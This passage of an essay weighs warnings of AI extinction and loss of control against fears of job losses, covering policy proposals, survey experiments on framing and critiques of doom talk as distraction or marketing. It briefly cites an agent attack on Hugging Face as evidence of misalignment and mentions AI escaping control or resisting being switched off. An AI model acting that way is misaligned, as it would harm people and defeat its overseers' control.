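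Wang had good reason to connect work with control, because he was imagining AI that outperforms people at nearly everything. If people lost their work to such AI, they could lose control as well, as Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment*.

Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, agreed with much of Wang's post but pointed out that Wang had not said Meta would slow down. Sanders cited Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. He called on the new Democratic majority in Congress to stop "the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs", halt the construction of data centres, pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. He named AI escaping human control as the danger, but his remark about greed added an economic complaint against the same companies.

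On 30 November, Amodei published a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposed laws based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside companies, "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", and a slower pace at the frontier. None of these is an employment policy. He still opposed stopping or pausing AI development, which he called infeasible and undesirable.

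Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei opens his essays with AI's great potential and asserts with little argument that everything will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### One word for several things

Trump's order defines "Super Intelligence" as anything that counts as artificial intelligence under an existing law. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that law's definition as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. That would presumably include software that suggests films, whereas nobody has built superintelligence in the researchers' sense.

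The two terms differ only by a space in print and sound the same in speech. The lawyer Jennifer Dickey, in *AI by any other name?*, already writes the federal term as one word. The table shows how much the meaning of a sentence can change.

| Sentence | With the researchers' meaning | With the order's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Superintelligence is arriving" | machines may soon outperform people at almost everything | AI of some kind is arriving, though it has existed for decades |
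| "Superintelligence is taking jobs" | false, because it doesn't exist | plausible for some young workers |
| "Congress should ban superintelligence" | nobody may build such a machine | nobody may use a spam filter |

A government report that "Super Intelligence" had eliminated clerical jobs might be accurate, but readers could conclude that the machines Coxon fears already exist. The confusion could also make people too relaxed. The White House used the new name for America.gov, a website where people can ask an AI system about government services. Someone who found the site helpful might wonder why anyone wants to ban superintelligence.

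The order gave Trump's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a legal definition and assess whether it should replace the existing one. Unless Congress changes the law, statutes will keep calling the technology "artificial intelligence" while agencies use another name.

"Replace" and "control" also have more than one meaning. A worker whom software replaces loses a job, but if nonhuman minds replace humanity, people lose everything. The 2023 letter used "replace us" right after its question about jobs. Wang fears that nobody will control AI, whereas Yann LeCun fears that a few people will. The Washington State broadcaster TVW quotes LeCun as saying that the biggest danger is "capture and centralized control of AI", because AI will influence what information people receive.

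### Does human-like language spread the fear?

Critics worry that describing AI as though it were a person makes people overestimate it. This could make them more afraid both of losing their jobs and of losing control. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested the idea on 815 people in the United States between January and May 2026. Each person answered questions about AI before and after reading a packet of articles.

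Four of the five groups read neutral explanations of either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest things such as films or products. For each technology, Hou and colleagues edited the same articles into a human-like version and a plainer one. In the human-like version, nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", which becomes "the mechanisms behind them" in the plainer version. The fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited articles about severe dangers from AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons.

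The questions about control included whether humans might become unable to turn off advanced AI. Those about work included whether AI would be as good as doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years, and whether people would prefer it to a human.

When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, 12 of their 13 measures favoured the conclusion that the human-like wording had no effect, including those for loss of control and for the replacement of workers overall. The remaining measure, on how good AI teachers would become, was inconclusive. For language models alone, the evidence was weaker and the result for loss of control was also inconclusive.

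People who read the articles about severe dangers took a less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. Their overall view of whether AI would replace human workers hardly changed. The data were about seven times as probable if the articles had no effect on this view as under the alternative Hou and colleagues tested. The result for loss of control was inconclusive.

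This suggests that a warning about catastrophe doesn't automatically make people more worried about jobs. But the group was small, and the questions about work did not cover unemployment. The questions about control differed before and after reading, so a change is harder to measure. Everyone read the articles only once, and Hou and colleagues note that repeated exposure might have a larger effect. They also didn't test an article that explicitly linked the two dangers, as the 2023 letter did.

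Several studies show that human-like descriptions of AI are common in research papers and the media, but they don't measure how often news stories combine fears of unemployment and extinction. The CBS article combines them in one sentence, but it is only one example.

### One speaker and one piece of evidence

A person can give both warnings without confusing them. Amodei, for example, has separate arguments and policies for the two dangers. But an audience may trust him equally on both. He knows a great deal about what Claude can do, which is relevant to both dangers, but he can't tell from this whether people who lose their jobs will find other work. That depends on wages, demand and new occupations, which economists understand better.

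His company also presents AI's effect on work as a business opportunity. Karpf writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was claiming a total addressable market of $30 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. That is roughly the American economy's annual output, so it presumably includes a lot of work that employers now pay people to do. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that Anthropic also listed "existential risk to humanity" among the risk factors in its prospectus for investors.

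The same evidence can also bear on both fears. As AI does more of the work at Anthropic, the company may get closer to an intelligence explosion, and programmers elsewhere have more reason to worry about their jobs. But predicting a catastrophe also requires evidence about the new models' aims, and predicting job losses requires evidence about the demand for cheaper software.

The claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, to which Wang seemed to be responding, has the same limits. If it is correct, it shows that AI can make a major contribution to mathematics, but not that universities will employ fewer mathematicians or that a machine able to write such a proof would resist being switched off.

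The attack on Hugging Face supports the fear of catastrophe because it is evidence of misalignment. But it may weaken the fear of job losses, because it gives employers a reason to keep people in jobs where a mistake or a break-in would be expensive. Anyone who cites the attack as a reason to expect mass unemployment should explain why companies would trust such agents with the work.

### One remedy for both

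Slowing AI down appeals to people with either fear, but they would need to slow different things. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk, after endorsing Amodei's essay, said research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help workers, because employers can't replace staff with a model they can't buy. It would do little to prevent an intelligence explosion, which could happen inside a company using models it never sells.

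Amodei's speed limit on recursive self-improvement would restrain research inside AI companies but not automation elsewhere. Sanders's proposed halt to data-centre construction could slow both research and adoption by limiting the supply of compute. It would also put some construction workers out of work.

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. In his view, the question was always what people would do with the extra time. To reduce the risk of losing control, companies would have to study their models and fix what they found. To protect workers, governments would have to pass quite different measures. Delaying a training run would give companies and governments time for this work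 without ensuring that they did it.

Progress on one problem could make the other worse. If companies used the time to build agents that reliably follow instructions, people would be less likely to lose control of them, but employers would also have less reason to keep a human accountant.

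## Does talk of extinction distract from jobs and other present harms?

Some critics think that warnings of human extinction do harm even when they are sincere. They claim that the warnings make the public care less about present harms, use up political effort and money, and serve AI companies. Experiments on readers can test the first claim. Testing the second requires records of bills, hearings and budgets, and testing the third requires evidence of what the companies gain by frightening people.

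### The critics' case

Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers make the most careful version of the distraction argument in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a response to the 2023 statement that compared extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. They accept that superintelligent AI could cause extinction but call this extremely unlikely. They argue that making extinction a global priority would take attention and money away from AI's biased decisions and its effects on workers and privacy, because governments pass only so many laws a year, researchers can study only so many problems, and people tend to look where others are looking.

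They also think rules written for superintelligence could get in the way of rules for present AI. For example, stopping developers from publishing their models might help contain a dangerous system, but it could also make AI less transparent and monopolies harder to prevent.

Richards and colleagues think people can wait to act on the risk of extinction. An AI system could do without humans only if mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories were automated, and people would see that automation coming. They compare the case for acting now to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. An infinite loss multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinite, so it would override every other concern.

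That comparison counts against arguments that rely on an infinite loss, but the case for acting doesn't depend on one. A 1 percent chance of killing 8.3 billion people amounts to 83 million expected deaths. The main disagreement is over whether the chance is anywhere near 1 percent, and many AI researchers put it higher. Waiting to act until factories are automated is also riskier if the danger is loss of control rather than extinction, because people could lose control of AI while they were still running its power stations.

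In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic doesn't dismiss the danger of superintelligence, but he argues that the debate about it misses the harm flawed AI is already doing. In one case reported by CNN, an American military analyst used a chatbot to prepare a report on a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship, and planes were already in the air when officials discovered the mistake. Marcetic also argues that students are losing the ability to think for themselves, and says that 95 percent of them use AI for assignments.

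The ship is a good example of a neglected danger, but it bears on both present harms and extinction. As Marcetic says, a war between the United States and China could threaten human survival. A rule requiring people to check intelligence reports written by AI would be useful to legislators worried about either present errors or future catastrophes.

The science writer Philip Ball is more concerned with who defines the problem. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate and that journalists defer to the people who build the technology. When Hinton said on *Newsnight* in September 2026 that a more than 10 percent chance of extinction was "not unreasonable", the presenter could only reply, "Wow. Oh my god." Ball thinks people should challenge the framing of such claims rather than the numbers.

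He is right that knowing how to build a language model doesn't make someone an authority on epidemics or nuclear weapons. But framing the issue differently doesn't show whether a forecast is correct, and people who might die would want to know that.

### Do frightening headlines crowd out other worries?

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public concern in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, included 3,000 Americans. The second, in May, included 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, included 4,800 Americans. Each person took part in only one experiment.

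Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Another read about AI's immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style wouldn't affect the results.

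Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated only AI's capability to cause each outcome. In the second, they instead rated the outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened. In the third, they rated all three.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected ratings of immediate risks. The adjusted P-value accounts for the large number of hypotheses in the study, and researchers usually call an effect statistically significant only if this value is below 0.05.

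| Rating of immediate risks | Experiment | Change | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | first | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

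If the headlines distracted people, these ratings should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, although only one rise was statistically significant. The other, the rating of impact in the second experiment, fell by 0.42 points, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment didn't reproduce that fall.

In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange, since human extinction would be much worse than biased software. Some may have rated extinction lower because they found it hard to believe, even though the question asked them to assume it had happened.

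These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about jobs or misinformation. In Hou and colleagues' smaller experiment, warnings of catastrophe also barely changed people's views on whether AI would replace workers. But participants didn't have to choose between the dangers when rating them, and someone who gives both eight out of ten may still have time to read about only one. In a newspaper, a story about extinction may also replace one about layoffs, and comparing its readers with people who read nothing doesn't measure the effect of losing the layoffs story.

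Each participant read five headlines once, so the experiments also can't show the effect of years of such coverage. They didn't study legislators, editors or funders, who have to ration their attention at work. A committee chair may worry equally about unemployment and extinction but have time for only one hearing. Hoes drew a suitably limited conclusion in the University of Zurich's announcement of the study, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

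### Bills, budgets and politicians' time

The evidence about political effort is much thinner. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the chips, investment and political conditions that AI depends on. They argue that fear of catastrophe is nevertheless influencing policy, and give several examples:

- Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction to the European Parliament in September 2023.
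- The Commission later appointed Bengio to chair a group working on its code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- The Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and made AI companies legally liable for harm.

These examples show that the warnings reached politicians, but not that they displaced other concerns. California's governor rejected SB 1047, and Bareis and colleagues don't identify a labour law that failed or a budget that shrank because of the warnings. They also say Musk's alliance with Trump may be the most striking example of such fears reaching political power. That looks doubtful now, since Trump dismissed warnings of an AI apocalypse as a hoax in September 2026.

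Bareis and colleagues argue that resources spent on one possible future must come from another future or from a present problem. This is true if the budget is fixed. Suppose a government spends $20 million a year on research into AI and employment. If it moves $5 million of this to research on loss of control, employment research has $5 million less. But if warnings about loss of control persuade parliament to provide an extra $5 million for that research, employment research keeps its full $20 million. Critics could still reply that parliament might have given the extra money to workers.

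Talk of extinction can take up politicians' limited time. In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticise Senator Bernie Sanders for hosting a panel on "The Existential Threat of AI". He could have spent that time on wages or working conditions. But he kept attacking the greed of technology companies while he campaigned against superintelligence, so he had hardly abandoned economic issues. One senator's schedule is also weak evidence of how a whole legislature spends its time.

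Some legislators have tried not to be distracted. The British House of Lords said that apocalyptic concerns were exaggerated and must not keep policymakers from more immediate issues, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. California has adopted both a disclosure law for frontier AI companies and a rule against leaving dismissals to AI alone. So a state can act on both dangers, though California might have done more for workers without the warnings of catastrophe. To find out, researchers would have to compare bills, hearings and grants before and after prominent warnings, but the critics mostly offer examples of politicians talking about extinction.

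### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that warnings of extinction promote AI by implying that a technology powerful enough to end the human race must be worth a huge investment. He calls the warnings "criti-hype", a term that Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. The New Republic's *The AI Giants' Doomsaying Is Also a Sales Pitch* notes that companies such as Anthropic regularly issue warnings and then raise tens of billions of dollars. But investors may have had other reasons to buy, so this sequence doesn't show that the warnings brought in the money.

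Noah Smith, an economics blogger, thinks the warnings are terrible advertising. Smith (2026), in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, imagines a salesman nobody would let into the house, because he is selling a microwave oven that cooks perfectly but leaves its owners unable to work and has a 2 to 25 percent chance of destroying humanity.

Seymour and Smith could both be right, because AI companies have more than one audience. The prospect of the most powerful technology ever made may attract investors but put off customers and make voters want to ban it. The companies' advertising suggests that they know this, since it seems to promise ordinary customers help with everyday tasks. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, studied more than 70 television commercials for AI and found themes such as efficiency and empowering entrepreneurs. Other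 commercials show AI organising a book club or helping a child write a fan letter.

AI companies have at least as much commercial motive to warn about job losses as to warn about catastrophe. The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* lists Amodei's forecast about entry-level work among the industry's frightening sales pitches. An employer who hears that AI could replace half of its junior staff also learns that it could save money on wages. Anyone who dismisses Amodei's warnings of catastrophe as marketing should therefore be just as suspicious of his warnings about unemployment.

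In the best version of the commercial argument, the warnings are sincere. Seymour accepts that Coxon and Hubinger, the Anthropic researchers whose warnings spread in September 2026, believe what they say. But he argues that the danger becomes a reason to keep building AI, because careful people think they must build it before careless people do. Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* says that insiders want to move the discussion from "Should we?" to "How should we?" In Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender similarly complains that companies direct attention away from environmental damage and the exploitation of workers.

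This describes some company leaders fairly well, such as Amodei, who warns of catastrophe but opposes stopping AI development. It doesn't describe Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to prohibit what the companies are trying to build. The companies may well have profited from the fear of extinction, but it is older than the industry. The AI researcher David Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee, in testimony published by openparliament.ca, that the idea that these concerns are a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false" because they go back decades. He allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate them to promote their products.

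### What costly acts can show

Actions are better evidence of belief when they require a sacrifice. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or cynical about the danger. If both kinds of company would issue a public warning, a warning should not change the observer's estimate. But if a sincere company would delay a new model 40 percent of the time and a cynical one only 10 percent, a delay should raise the estimated chance of sincerity from 50 to 80 percent, since 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

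Resignations are probably the strongest evidence, because the person gives up a job and the company gains little. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and Coxon left Anthropic in 2026. Fortune (2026) counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable resignation or mass statement over safety at leading AI companies since 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, but people who sign a letter give up much less than those who resign, especially when senior colleagues sign it too.

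Defector observes that nearly everyone who makes these predictions goes on working for the companies. That is a fair reason for suspicion, but it doesn't prove they are insincere. Some may believe they can reduce the danger from inside, though well-paid employees also have a financial motive to believe that.

A company's motives are harder to judge when it withholds a model as too dangerous. OpenAI said in 2019 that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous for general release, then released it anyway. The Straits Times says the only result was more curiosity about the company's work. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Mythos model to a few approved companies, including Apple and Amazon, because it was so good at finding security flaws. Anthropic gave up sales but gained publicity and influential partners.

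A company that delays training can lose its lead, so Anthropic's decision to delay its next frontier model from November 2026 to January 2027 is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. But the delay was short, and the legal limits that Amodei proposed at the same time would also slow his competitors.

None of this settles whether the warnings are true. Coxon could sincerely believe them and be mistaken, and a company could be right even if its motives were cynical. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning isn't evidence either way, so someone who put the risk at 10 percent before hearing it should still put it at 10 percent afterwards.

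Critics have motives too. Agüera y Arcas, for example, is a vice president at Google, which might benefit if governments worried less about superintelligence. That doesn't make his essay wrong, just as Anthropic's plan to sell shares doesn't make Amodei's wrong.

Seymour, writing in Jacobin, does address the danger itself. He argues that a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, so researchers are wrong to treat the goals they ascribe to it as real causes. If he is right, this counts against the warnings no matter who issues them. But he accepts that describing AI as if it had goals can predict its behaviour in some circumstances, and people's safety depends on how it behaves.

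### The opposite complaint

Some people object that talk of familiar harms distracts from extinction. *Big bang, low bar* criticises a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" because AI poses risks today. The paper says that critics like *Nature*'s editors want to push existential risk aside or into the distant future.

Besides dividing attention, listing loss of control alongside unemployment and biased software can make it look like another problem that governments will manage in the usual way, by waiting for data, trying a policy, and correcting it if it fails. That approach would not work against a disaster that people can't undo.

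Richards and colleagues claim that a focus on existential risk can weaken work on known harms, but that "the converse is not true". But if attention is limited, as they argue, the converse should also be true, because money that a government spends on retraining clerks can't also be spent on testing models. Their claim is more plausible when one measure addresses both kinds of risk. For example, people who learn to resist scammers who use AI may also be harder for a hostile AI system to manipulate.

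Campaigners have a practical reason to emphasise familiar harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction have failed to produce lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and don't see how the story involves them. People become more concerned when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health.

A campaigner who wants limits on superintelligence might therefore do better by talking about layoffs. But people who join because of layoffs may be satisfied once the government insures their wages, and may have no interest in limits on training runs.

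Shared opposition to AI companies could keep the two groups together longer. *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), another article in the same socialist magazine, Jacobin, takes both labour disruption and security dangers seriously and argues that managing them will mean confronting the industry's concentrated power. The groups might still disagree about what to do with that power. Breaking up a dominant company could help workers and customers, but it could also leave more developers racing to build superintelligence.

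The evidence for this complaint is no better than the evidence for the critics' claim about politics. Hoes and Gilardi had one group read only about immediate harms, but their published test of distraction covers only the effect of the headlines about extinction. Researchers could use the same design to test whether reading about lost jobs makes people less worried about losing control of AI.
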